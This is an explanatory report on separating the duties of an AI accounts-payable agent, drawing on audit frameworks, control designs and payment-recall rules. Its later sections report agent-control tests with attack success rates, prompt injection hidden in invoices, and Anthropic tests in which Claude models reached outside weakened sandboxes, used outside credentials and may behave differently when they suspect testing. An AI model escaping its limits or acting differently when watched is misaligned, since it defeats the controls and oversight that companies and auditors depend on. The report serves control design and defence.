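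Managers told the GSA Office of Inspector General that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA removed all three from its policy. GSA had founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, whose guide recommended robust monitoring. The audit covered IT security at one agency and did not test payment controls, so it cannot establish how often such checks lapse elsewhere. The audit still gives reason to ask for proof that the evening tests run and that someone follows up on failures.

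### How close auditors and advisers come to this view

KPMG comes close to this view when it describes existing control considerations for AI, including where and when people review its work, as "equally applicable" to agents. But the same document lists segregation conflicts among the novel risks of agentic workflows. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to match the amount of human review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. That implies some low-risk tasks need less segregation, but paying suppliers is unlikely to be low-risk.

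In *Artificial Intelligence*, the accounting firm BDO has auditors determine which of the familiar IT general controls are relevant to each component of an AI system, including its agents. A Government Technology article argues that companies can adapt the categories of control that protect financial systems, and it includes segregation of duties among the lessons to carry over. Emett regards COSO's general framework as a durable basis for controlling generative AI and also describes segregation of duties in accounting systems as still necessary.

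These sources support keeping the existing framework for agents, which is a weaker position than accepting later checks in place of segregation. Uniqus rejects that substitution in a similar receivables case, arguing that one system identity that can propose, justify and post a credit combines duties a company should keep apart.

Some advisers doubt even the weaker position. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they still rely on point-in-time walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a transaction through the process, to test systems that do not behave the same way each time. A June 2026 article in FEI Daily, the outlet of one of COSO's sponsoring bodies, argues that the frameworks most organisations use "weren't built for this".

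### What the view assumes about timing, records and reviewers

This view holds only if finding a bad payment the next morning is soon enough. It usually is for the accounts, since the company can correct the ledger before it reports, but correcting the ledger does not recover stolen money. Slow follow-up also adds to the exposure. If a fault affects every payment and the accountant takes two more working days to act on the first exceptions, the agent will have paid out roughly another $950,000.

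The tests must also use records that the agent neither wrote nor influenced. The bank's list reliably shows where the money went but not whether the company owed it, so the tests also need independent orders, delivery records and bank details. If the company filled its register from the supplier records that the agent creates, the third test would compare the agent's work with itself. The agent must also be unable to change the tests, their thresholds or the list of exceptions.

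Finally, somebody has to investigate the exceptions properly. The accounting firm Schneider Downs observes that compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already relies heavily on human review and approval as a compensating control. Running the tests on every payment leaves the accountant less to read but adds false alarms. If each of the four tests wrongly flags 2% of payments, and no payment fails more than one, the accountant will have about 160 false alarms a month, or nearly eight a working day, mixed in with the nine false payments.

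Better software may reduce that number. KPMG's *AI in Control* describes an industrial client that used AI to review possible segregation breaches, which had been slow and error-prone by hand. KPMG says its improvements to the system reduced false cases and cut risk exposure by 90%, but it was promoting its own service and does not explain how it measured exposure. Even with fewer false alarms, the accountant would need time to question a payment that looks ordinary, and enough standing to suspend an agent the rest of the company depends on.

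## The case that an agent's duties must be separated before it acts

The opposing view is that a company should divide an agent's duties before it acts, and rely on later checks only if it cannot. Frameworks allow substitutes for segregation largely to help organisations with too few staff to divide duties. The company with the payables agent, however, chose to give one login three permissions and could quickly remove any of them.

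In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Palacio, an IT analyst for a Californian county, says an AI system should never choose its own goals, authorise its own actions or check its own results. Palacio states no exceptions, but takes the rule from financial systems, where small offices have long needed them.

### Unable to segregate, or unwilling

The card industry's rules support this view most clearly because they require a documented constraint, while COSO and GAO require only that segregation be impractical. Under AS 2201, the auditor considers whether a substitute works, not why the company needed it. A US public company could therefore satisfy its auditor with checks after the agent acts, even if it chose them for convenience. In that case, the only argument for separating duties first is that it is prudent.

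O'Connor and Bloomfield illustrate the card industry's distinction with a made-up rule that staff must cycle to work every day to limit air pollution. Taking a shuttle bus in bad weather is an acceptable substitute, but riding a quad bike breaks the rule. A company that segregates no duties but checks every payment the same evening falls between the two. It is like an employee who takes the shuttle bus on a sunny day, which still keeps the air clean even though the weather did not prevent cycling.

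In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, a dispute over a stolen payment, a US appeals court considered a firm's claim that it had too few staff for dual control (Wollman, 2014). The Missouri firm held money for the parties to property sales. Its bank offered dual control, in which one employee enters a transfer and a second approves it from a separate login. The firm signed a waiver declining it, and later declined again because one employee was often alone in the office. In March 2010, a thief who had obtained another employee's login sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

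The court left the loss with the firm. Wollman pointed out that the employee who was often alone had no authority to make transfers, and that the two who had it worked full-time. One could have entered a transfer in the morning and the other approved it in the afternoon, since the firm generally knew in advance when a sale would close. The firm could also have authorised more employees. The ruling concerned who bears a loss under commercial law, so it does not bind auditors, but the same points are a good test of any claim that segregation is impossible. For example, most supplier invoices can also wait an afternoon for approval.

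Wollman also thought it unlikely that two employees of one company would fall for the same fraudulent email. Three copies of one AI model with separate logins might not give that protection, because an email that deceives one copy may deceive the others.

### Running the tests before the payment

The evening tests described earlier make it harder for the company to say that it cannot separate the agent's duties. Three of the four compare a payment with information that exists before the money leaves: the order and delivery record, the register of bank details and the order's value. The company could run the same program before each payment and give the bank login to the program instead of the agent. The agent could then prepare payments but not release them. Only the fourth test, which compares the ledger with the bank's list, has to wait until after the payment.

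At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, moving the three tests would delay about 120 genuine payments a month, or nearly six a working day. The accountant would have had to investigate these false alarms anyway, but suppliers would now wait for their money during the investigation.

### Designs that divide an agent's authority

Software designers have proposed several versions of this split. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can only propose an action, and a separate step with fixed rules decides whether to authorise it. The agent's reasoning has no effect on any outside system until that step authorises the action.

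*L3M* (2026) presents a system for running agents in which an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. It also offers optional patterns, such as having one agent build a program and another run it, where the builder cannot run the finished program and the runner cannot change it. A version for accounts payable might have one agent prepare payments and another release them.

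*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that a company lets its AI agents consult. No one, however senior, can approve a version they wrote. The system enforces this rule whenever any program changes a document's status, so tampering with the user interface does not bypass it. A company can also run the system in an "ungoverned" mode, in which one author can write and publish alone.

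GitHub, which hosts software projects, already applies a similar rule to its coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approval for changes, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot approve it, and another reviewer must. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this rule is meant to ensure an independent review. On the same principle, a manager who tells the payables agent to pay an invoice should not also approve the payment.

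Since September 2026, project administrators have also been able to count an approval from Copilot's own reviewing tool towards the required number. This option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). An organisation that drops human approval has therefore changed a setting, and would struggle to argue that it had no alternative because of the software.

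Splitting software into components does not by itself divide authority. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two arrangements for a bank transfer that have the same number of components. In one, the agent's side also controls the policy service, the credentials and the means of updating them, so the agent in effect authorises itself. In the other, a separate party controls the final checkpoint and the rules for accepting a transfer. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) likewise consider a split enforceable only if credentials, privileges and failure domains (groups of components that one fault can disable together) are separate too. If the payables agent could edit the rules of the program that releases its payments, or read that program's bank password, it would still control the whole transaction.

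### How well the designs performed in tests

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a design for financial transactions. The agent fills in a structured request that includes the recipient, amount, asset and payment route. A separate control system with fixed rules checks the request against the agent's mandate, the current policy and any approvals required. It then issues a permit that works once, expires, and covers only those details. The payment system verifies the permit before it moves any money. If the agent substituted another bank account after approval, the permit would no longer match the transaction.

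Gong and colleagues compared three arrangements on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment, 36 of which were attempts at an unauthorised transaction. An agent with direct access completed all 36. Policy checks within the agent's own workflow stopped 16, including ones with excessive amounts or missing approvals, but let through every attempt that substituted a recipient or reused an authorisation. The separated design stopped all 36. All three allowed the eight valid transactions.

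These results show only that the mechanisms work as designed. Gong and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences, used no live AI model, and did not test a stolen key or a compromised control system. They expected perfect scores wherever a mechanism was mandatory. Eight valid cases are also too few to show how often the design would delay legitimate work.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a larger test on the commands and file changes of agents that operate a computer. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. The 313 cases included ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands and disguised dangerous commands. The table gives results for 117 disguised attacks and 54 ordinary tasks. It omits one arrangement, which accepted a different form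 of input.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design plus sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last improvement came from the sandbox, which limits where on the computer a program can write. It confines the agent's actions but does not divide duties. A rough equivalent in payables is a bank that refuses to pay any account outside an approved list.

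The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect. That is a similar rate, but the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. Jing used a single Windows machine and did not test agents that collude. The figures may understate what a human approver could add, because Jing counted every request for human approval as if the agent had approved its own request.

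Separating duties led to six refusals in 54 ordinary tasks, or 11%. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox, which allowed work in different folders. The gate refused none of the tasks on its own, so better configuration might prevent some of the refusals. With so few tasks, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. If a split wrongly stopped 11% of the payables agent's payments, about 220 a month would need attention, but the rate for file operations is a poor guide to the rate for invoices.

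In an early version of the design, an attacker could get a file approved and then alter it before it ran. With a check of the file's exact contents just before it ran, the design blocked 90.3% of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3%. The equivalent fraud in payables is to change the bank account after someone has approved the invoice, so an approval has to lock in the account as well as the amount.

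Jing also tried the easier method of instructing AI models to require approval before any dangerous action. Three models each judged 150 cases five times, at a setting that should minimise variation. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases. A company should not count a rule such as "ask before paying a new supplier" as segregation if it appears only in the agent's instructions.

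### Small firms, fixed software and slow approvals

A sole trader can separate duties even with nobody else to approve the agent's work. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* recommends "at least two sets of eyes", which a sole trader does not have, but giving the agent some of the trader's work makes a new division possible. The agent can prepare the payments and the trader can release them on the bank's website.

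This works less well if the only human is an employee handling other people's money. If a town's only clerk both instructs the agent and approves its payments, the clerk is in the position that GitHub's rule forbids. The town would still need a council member or an outside accountant to approve the payments.

Software can be a more convincing obstacle. If an accounting product offers only full access or none, the company cannot remove just one of the agent's permissions. It may still be able to divide the work at its bank, since the escrow firm's bank offered dual control on its own platform. The card industry's rules do not accept poor planning as a constraint, so a company that bought an all-or-nothing product last year, knowing that an agent would use it, would find it hard to claim one.

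Approvals do slow the work. By default, GitHub's automated checks do not run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that this delays feedback, and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the approval despite the security risks. An approver who spent three minutes on each of the payables agent's 95 payments for the day would need nearly five hours.

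The company could avoid most of that by letting the fixed tests clear ordinary payments and having a person authorise only new suppliers and changes of bank details, perhaps two a day. A false invoice from an established supplier could still be paid if it passed the tests. Gong and colleagues also reserve human approval for large, novel or ambiguous transactions, but warn that such exceptions can become a bottleneck or a way around the controls.

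An approver who accepts every request without checking it adds little except delay. In the escrow case, dual control would have held the thief's transfer in a queue, where a second employee might have noticed that nobody had asked for it, but an inattentive one would have released it. Inattention is a serious objection to human approval, but it is not a reason to prefer later checks, because an accountant reviewing exceptions after the money has gone can be just as inattentive.

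### Showing that duties cannot be segregated

Duties will rarely be impossible to segregate across an entire process run by an agent, though they may be impossible to segregate at one step for a time. A company could not segregate duties for supplier payments if neither its accounting software nor its bank could hold a payment for separate authorisation. The same would be true if it could not build or buy an independent gate and had no suitable approver, inside or outside the company, who was independent of whoever instructs the agent. In other kinds of work, an action might be useless unless the agent took it within seconds, but a program with fixed rules could often authorise even that action in time.

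An agent's duties are not impossible to segregate merely because one login was quicker to set up or because approvals would slow the agent down. A company in that position may have good commercial reasons and effective later checks, but it should record that it decided against segregation.

The card industry's worksheet, of which WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet* is an unofficial copy, is a useful model for the paperwork because it starts with the constraint. The PCI Security Standards Council expects such documents to make sense without unwritten background knowledge. An organisation that cannot meet a requirement on one system and chooses not to on another must document the two separately. For the payables agent, the file might contain:

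- a list of the agent's permissions, with the result of trying to remove each one
- written answers from the software vendor and the bank on whether they can hold a payment for a second approval
- the people considered as approvers, including outsiders, and why each was unsuitable
- the cost of an independent gate, and the delay it caused in a trial, compared with the dates when invoices fall due
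- a date for trying again, such as the next software upgrade or the next hire in finance

The results of a trial run are better evidence than an explanation. The escrow firm had only an email explaining that an employee was often alone in the office, and the court rejected that reason after looking at who was allowed to make transfers.

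## The case for accepting substitutes within set limits

A middle view would let one agent both approve and pay invoices, provided that the company caps the agent's authority in advance and covers the remaining risk with checks the agent cannot influence. Together they limit how much can go wrong in a day and for how many days. Petty cash works the same way. One employee performs three incompatible duties: approving small claims, paying them and keeping the record. But the employee can't lose more than the tin holds, and a manager refills it only after reviewing the receipts.

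### What COSO's guidance supports

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) is the closest thing to an official statement of this view. It applies COSO's 2013 framework, which Deloitte calls the most commonly used framework for evaluating internal control over financial reporting. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the February document as guidance that does not update the 2013 framework or cover every risk and control. Companies are not required to follow it, though an auditor may ask why a company departed from it.

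COSO treats AI outputs as claims that need validation, and wants people to check them in proportion to the risk. Managers should consider how much harm an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to notice. Where the impact is significant, COSO suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the final decision. Most companies would call supplier payments significant, so this advice favours having a person or a fixed-rule program make that decision.

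One of COSO's examples, by contrast, lets an AI agent both reconcile accounts and post the resulting entry without prior approval. The agent may do this only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a logged record. Staff then sample later entries to confirm that they are accurate, and watch for changes in the model's behaviour.

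The payables agent could work the same way, but a ledger entry is much easier to undo than a payment, and COSO does not extend the example to payments.

In another of COSO's examples, a limit failed safely. A shared services centre used AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. At month-end, a wrong currency setting sent several matches to the exception queue, which delayed closing the accounts by two days. An error in the other direction might have let the system post bad matches unnoticed.

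### Separating configuration from review

COSO calls for segregation of duties, but mainly between people. Those who can change an AI system's settings should not also approve or review its output. These settings include its confidence thresholds, the sources it consults and its prompt (its written instructions). Uniqus describes an untracked change to a prompt as "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English".

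Suppose an IT manager could edit the payables agent's prompt and also clear its exceptions. The manager could tell the agent to accept invoices from a friend's company without a purchase order, then approve any that the checks flagged. If an accountant cleared the exceptions instead, the two would have to collude to get the flagged invoices paid.

This moves segregation from the individual payment to the system that makes the payments. A defender of the middle view can argue that segregation belongs there, because the agent has nothing to gain from theft and the most likely insider thief is someone who can change its settings. The argument is weaker against outsiders. A fraudster can hide an instruction in an invoice (prompt injection) and influence the agent without changing its settings. Separating configuration from review does little to prevent this.

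COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company lets a system do more and more without review. For example, a busy manager might raise the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $25,000 after six months without problems. COSO recommends that the company lock such settings and require several people to approve a change.

An agent can also create a conflict of duties while it works. COSO warns that AI-driven workflows can adapt in real time and produce hidden conflicts if nobody governs the changes. Suppose the accountant is on leave and the payables agent forwards a queried invoice to the manager who ordered the goods, because that manager usually replies fastest. If the manager approves it, the same person has ordered the goods and approved the bill, although nobody's permissions have changed.

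To prevent this, COSO recommends simulating changes to the routing rules before they go live, testing unusual cases and counting the conflicts that occur. In COSO's example, an AI system sent an audit file to a junior employee because someone had tagged the employee's expertise incorrectly. The company then required a second check before the system routed high-risk files.

### When managers rely on the agent

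How much evidence a company needs about an AI system depends partly on whether its managers rely on the output as part of the evidence for a control's design or operation. COSO illustrates this working definition of reliance with two examples:

- **Reliance.** AI matches journal entries, the individual entries in the ledger, to their supporting documents. Managers approve the posting using only the AI's output.
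- **No reliance.** AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and documents the review.

A company whose managers rely on AI should record the prompt, configuration and model version. It should also be able to explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and produce enough evidence that the control works.

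Suppose the payables agent flags an invoice that is $300 above the order and adds a note that the buyer agreed by email to a delivery charge. An accountant who approves the invoice without opening the email is relying on the agent's claim rather than checking it, even though the check may take only one click.

COSO also recommends that someone occasionally redo automated reconciliations by hand. This could catch errors that both the agent and any automated tests miss.

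These ideas are still developing, and KPMG calls AI reliance an "emerging topic". COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change, with companies setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other measures instead of a single pass-or-fail test. An auditor applying AS 2201 would still ask whether a material misstatement could get through.

COSO's guidance gives no test for whether a compensating control over an agent is good enough, and it does not address whether one agent may approve an invoice and then pay it. A US public company therefore has to use AS 2201's precision requirement to judge whether its limits and checks are adequate.

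### What the accounting firms ask for

KPMG recommends treating agents as privileged users. A company should give them only the access they need, make their actions traceable and ensure that people can intervene or shut them down. It should also look for segregation conflicts before an agentic workflow goes live.

Many companies will get their agents from their accounting software vendor, and may expect to rely on the vendor's SOC 1 report for assurance about them. In a SOC 1 report, an independent auditor reports on the service provider's controls that affect its customers' accounts. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not address all the risks of agents, and that customers may be unable to see or control how the vendor governs the AI model.

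KPMG therefore advises customers to check that the report's control objectives explicitly cover AI risks. If the vendor depends on an important subcontractor, such as the company that runs the model, the customer should get that firm's report too. The conclusions in SOC 1 reports also depend on customers operating certain controls themselves, and KPMG expects companies to rely more on these controls as vendors build AI into their products. A certificate for the vendor's AI governance is no substitute for a SOC 1 report, because it generally does not address the points in a process where errors could enter the accounts. For the payables agent, a clean SOC 1 report might show that the vendor controls changes to its software, but not how often the agent pays a false invoice.

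Limits on each agent can also miss what several agents do together. PwC describes an unnamed technology company, possibly hypothetical, with agents in four software systems. The agents handled sales, revenue entries, purchases of outside services and sales commissions, and no single agent had conflicting permissions. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission was more than the company had earned after outside costs. PwC advises companies to test segregation of duties across the whole chain of transactions.

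The company with the payables agent could have the same problem. If it later let a purchasing agent place orders, one agent could order goods that nobody wanted and the other could pay for them, with both staying within their limits. The evening test that traces each payment to an employee's order would also lose its value if it began to accept the purchasing agent's orders.

Deloitte recommends agreeing early with internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. It also suggests monitoring the number and size of transactions and how often people override the AI. KPMG adds that a company that fixes its AI system after a problem should consider whether the problem was also a control deficiency. A company that lowers the payables agent's limit after a bad payment might therefore still need to assess whether its controls were deficient.

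Uniqus's general advice comes closest to the middle view. It recommends authority limits that software enforces and project teams cannot relax, including a ban on payments above an approved amount, and says the aim is not to ban autonomy altogether. But its payables design is stricter, because the agent that proposes a payment cannot release it.

None of this advice has the force of a regulator's rule. KPMG, Deloitte and PwC cite no statement from the PCAOB, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the UK's Financial Reporting Council on whether one agent may hold incompatible duties. Such a statement may exist, but firms advising on this subject would probably have cited it. Uniqus expects regulation to evolve and tells companies to apply their existing disciplines for financial controls, technology and vendors in the meantime.

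### A package for the payables agent

Under the middle view, the company might keep its single agent and adopt the following package. The amounts are illustrative.

| Limit or check | Operated by | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts on an approved list. A member of the finance staff adds each account after telephoning the supplier. | Bank and finance staff | Invented suppliers and altered bank details |
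| Payments above $10,000 wait for a person to release them. | Bank | Large single losses |
| The agent can pay out $350,000, and gets a new allowance only after an accountant has dealt with the previous day's exceptions. | Bank and accountant | A fault that affects many payments |
| The agent cannot change its own prompt, thresholds or limits. Any change needs both the IT manager and the finance director. | Access controls | Gradual loosening of the limits |
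| Every evening, the four tests compare the day's payments with the bank's list, the orders and deliveries, and the register of bank details. A fifth test adds up what each supplier received that week. | Fixed-rule program | False, duplicate and split invoices |
| An accountant repeats the checks on a sample of payments by hand. | Accountant | Errors that the program misses |
| The company keeps the invoices, prompt and model versions, test results and decisions where the agent cannot alter them. | Separate storage | Lack of evidence for the auditor |

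The person who adds suppliers must not be able to release payments. Otherwise the company would have moved a dangerous combination of duties from the agent to an employee. Uniqus also recommends a daily comparison of the number of invoices received with the number processed. If the agent had ignored an invoice, this would reveal it sooner than a monthly check of suppliers' statements would.

Suppose a tenth of the company's payments exceed $10,000 and total $4 million a month. A person would release these 200 payments, or nearly ten a working day. The agent would make the other 1,800 by itself. Those are worth $6 million a month, or about $286,000 a working day, so a daily allowance of $350,000 leaves some room for busy days.

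If a fault affected every payment, the agent could pay out at most $350,000 before it had to stop, which is less than the company's materiality threshold of $500,000. The allowance would have to renew only after the accountant had done their work, because automatic renewal would let the total reach $700,000 by the second evening. The drawback is that suppliers wait for payment whenever the accountant is away and nobody else can do the job.

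The caps are much less useful against small losses that add up over time. The agent would still pay out $72 million a year by itself, or 144 times materiality, and undetected errors totaling 0.7% of that amount would materially misstate the accounts. A single supplier could receive $10,000 every week, or $520,000 a year, without exceeding the payment limit. The company has to rely on the evening tests to catch that, and those tests are weakest for services.

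The manual sample gives some assurance about errors that get past the tests, but it has to be large. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.7%, the accountant would have to check about 430 randomly chosen payments and find no errors. The agent makes that many payments in five days, and checking them at three minutes each would take more than 21 hours. The calculation assumes that the errors are of average size and that the accountant recognises every one.

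A new version of the model could make an old sample useless. When an important control depends on the model's behaviour, Uniqus treats the old and new versions as different controls. It recommends running a new workflow in shadow first, on live invoices but without changing the ledger. The company could do the same with each new version of the model and have the accountant check most of the 430 cases before it paid anyone.

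An auditor might still find a deficiency, because the agent would both approve and pay $72 million of invoices a year, most of them without a prior check. For goods, the package would probably be precise enough to keep that deficiency from being a material weakness, since the evening tests examine individual payments. For services, that would depend on how much the company spends on them and who confirms the work.

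Advocates of separating duties first would ask why the agent should release any payments when the company could route them all through a fixed-rule program. The better answer is that a company could set many of the package's limits with its bank, without building a program that every payment must pass through. That argument is weaker once the company has written the same tests for the evening. Speed is a poor argument for the package because, on the earlier assumptions, the program would hold up about 120 genuine payments a month, fewer than the 200 that the $10,000 limit sends to a person.

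### Whether agents stay within their limits

The package works only if the agent cannot or does not get around its limits. The AI company Anthropic tests its Claude models for this kind of behaviour in sandboxes, which restrict the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which the models had routine tasks. Anthropic had deliberately weakened each sandbox and left something outside it that would help. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models had.

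In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These rates are probably not directly comparable with the range of a fifth to a third, because a model can look outside its sandbox without using what it finds.

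Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, so a payables agent would be more likely to use Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards would not obviously change how Fable responds to a payment limit.

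Every test scenario contained a temptation, so the company should not apply the 3.1% rate to all of the agent's payments. Most invoices give an agent no reason to look for a way around its limits. The 200 payments above $10,000 are closer to the test conditions, because a limit stops the agent from finishing its task. If the finance director's bank password were in a shared folder each time, a 3.1% rate would mean about six breaches a month, and a 39% rate would mean 78. Keeping the password out of the agent's reach would remove that opportunity with any model.

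The rate in ordinary work could also be higher than the 3.1% found in the test, if the model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites separate automated audits that linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

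Clear instructions seem to help keep models inside a sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that with simple measures, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often, and one measure they discuss is describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. If a model reached outside in a third of cases, a 96% reduction would still leave about one case in 75.

The company should therefore tell the payables agent its limits and have the bank enforce them through a login that the agent cannot use. Uniqus recommends an alert whenever an agent tries to change a supplier's record. An attempt to exceed a payment limit should also trigger an alert, and the accountant should withhold the next day's allowance until someone finds out why the agent tried.

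## Whether a later check comes in time

The value of a detective control depends on what someone can still do about the error it finds. If the evening tests find a payment to an invented supplier, the company may be able to recover the money, and it can stop the agent from making another. Each day of delay makes recovery harder and prevention less useful. Even a check that finds every bad payment can do little more than document the loss if it runs after the thief has emptied the account.

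### How much goes wrong before someone stops it

The company can estimate its exposure to a fault, meaning the total value of the bad payments the agent makes before someone stops it, by multiplying four numbers:

**Exposure = payments per day × error rate × average value × days until someone finds and stops the fault**

The payables agent makes 100 payments a day, averaging $5,000 each, in a month of 20 working days. Suppose 5% of them are wrong and the check catches every bad one, which an ordinary bank reconciliation would not. A month-end check would find 100 bad payments worth $500,000, equal to the company's materiality threshold, while a daily check would find the first five, worth $25,000, on the first evening.

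Both results are optimistic, because the exposure keeps growing until someone fixes the fault. If the staff take another five working days to finish the month-end reconciliation and the agent keeps paying, the exposure reaches $625,000. If the accountant takes two more days to act on the daily check, it reaches $75,000. If nobody fixes the fault, the daily check finds another five bad payments every evening, and the month's total is again 100 bad payments.

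On these figures the agent pays out $500,000 a day, so a fault becomes material in one divided by the error rate days. A fault that affects one payment in five becomes material in five days, and one that affects one payment in a hundred takes 100 days. A daily check followed by a prompt stop therefore keeps almost any fault it can detect below materiality.

Frequent checking can partly make up for weak detection. If the daily check recognises only one bad payment in ten, it still has a 41% chance each day of catching at least one of the five, and takes about two and a half days on average to do so. That is soon enough if the bad payments share a cause that the accountant can identify and fix. Frequent checking helps much less with the scattered misreadings that an agent, unlike a bot, may make.

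The formula also assumes that the agent works at its usual pace. A clerk can make mistakes only as fast as they can type, but an agent stuck in a loop might pay a week's 500 invoices a second time within minutes. That would cost $2.5 million before the first evening check. If the agent overpays a $5,000 invoice by $300, however, only the $300 is at risk, so the formula should use the average value of the error rather than of the invoice.

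### Which errors a company can undo

| Error by the agent | Usual remedy | When the remedy may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger entry | A correcting entry | After the company publishes its accounts |
| Supplier paid twice | A reversal through the bank, or credit against the next bill | After the reversal deadline, if the supplier will not cooperate |
| Payment to a fraudster | A recall request and a freeze on the account | Once the fraudster moves the money |
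| Deleted supplier records | Restoring a backup | If there is no intact backup |
| One supplier's bank details emailed to another | A request to delete the email | As soon as the recipient reads or copies it |

Some of these limits depend on preparation. In its advice on ransomware, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recommends offline backups that nobody can alter or delete. Such backups would also let a company restore records its agent had deleted. No comparable preparation can retrieve information that someone outside the company has already read.

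Ethisphere, which advises companies on ethics and compliance, suggests spot-checking low-risk output that a company can reverse, but reviewing medium-risk work before any external action. A draft payment schedule would qualify for spot-checks. Sending the money is an external action, so on this advice the company should review the work first.

### How payment recall works

Many US companies pay suppliers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves transfers between banks in batches. A company can send a second entry to reverse a mistaken payment. Nacha, which governs the network, requires the reversal to reach the receiving bank within five banking days of the original payment's settlement (*Reversals and Enforcement*). Permitted reasons for a reversal include a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount and certain wrong dates.

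A bill paid twice clearly qualifies for reversal. A payment to an invented supplier probably does not, because the account and amount matched the company's instructions. The receiving bank may send back a reversal that is late or made for an unlisted reason.

Even a valid reversal can fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank does not have to process one and may return it if the account holds too little money. The Clearing House (2021), a US payments company, said that a sender whose reversal of a duplicate payment was returned for insufficient funds could try again, but only within the original five banking days.

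The sender's bank can also ask the receiving bank to return a payment. Since April 2025, the receiving bank has had to report the status of such a request within 10 banking days (Nacha, 2024). An answer could therefore arrive a week after the deadline for a reversal.

A month-end check misses this deadline for most payments. If it finishes on the last working day and the company sends reversals at once, the company can try to recover only the payments that settled in the last five days, or about 25 of the 100 bad ones. If half of the reversals sent in time succeed and no other money comes back, the company loses about $437,500 with the month-end check and $12,500 with a daily check that stops the fault on the first evening. The month-end check leads to 20 times the exposure but 35 times the loss, because delay adds bad payments and makes the earlier ones harder to recover.

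Wire transfers, which banks send individually, offer less protection. BankersOnline's *Required to Return Recalled Wire?* (2017) advises bank staff that a wire is final once accepted. The receiving bank can choose whether to return it, and usually wants the sending bank to promise to cover any resulting claim.

### How often the money comes back

A fraud victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, its recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved and the team knows where, it can ask the next bank for a freeze too.

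In 2025 the FBI used its Financial Fraud Kill Chain process in 3,900 incidents involving attempted thefts totaling $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. For transfers within the United States, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61%. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 52% for international transfers.

These rates probably overstate a typical victim's chances. The FBI received 24,768 complaints that year about business email compromise alone, fraud in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager by email, so most victims' cases never entered the process. Those that did involved about $300,000 on average, or 60 times the payables agent's average payment. Money that is frozen must also still be returned to the victim.

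Some recoveries depend on luck. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. After the buyer reported the fraud, the FBI's team arranged a freeze. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank issued a recall.

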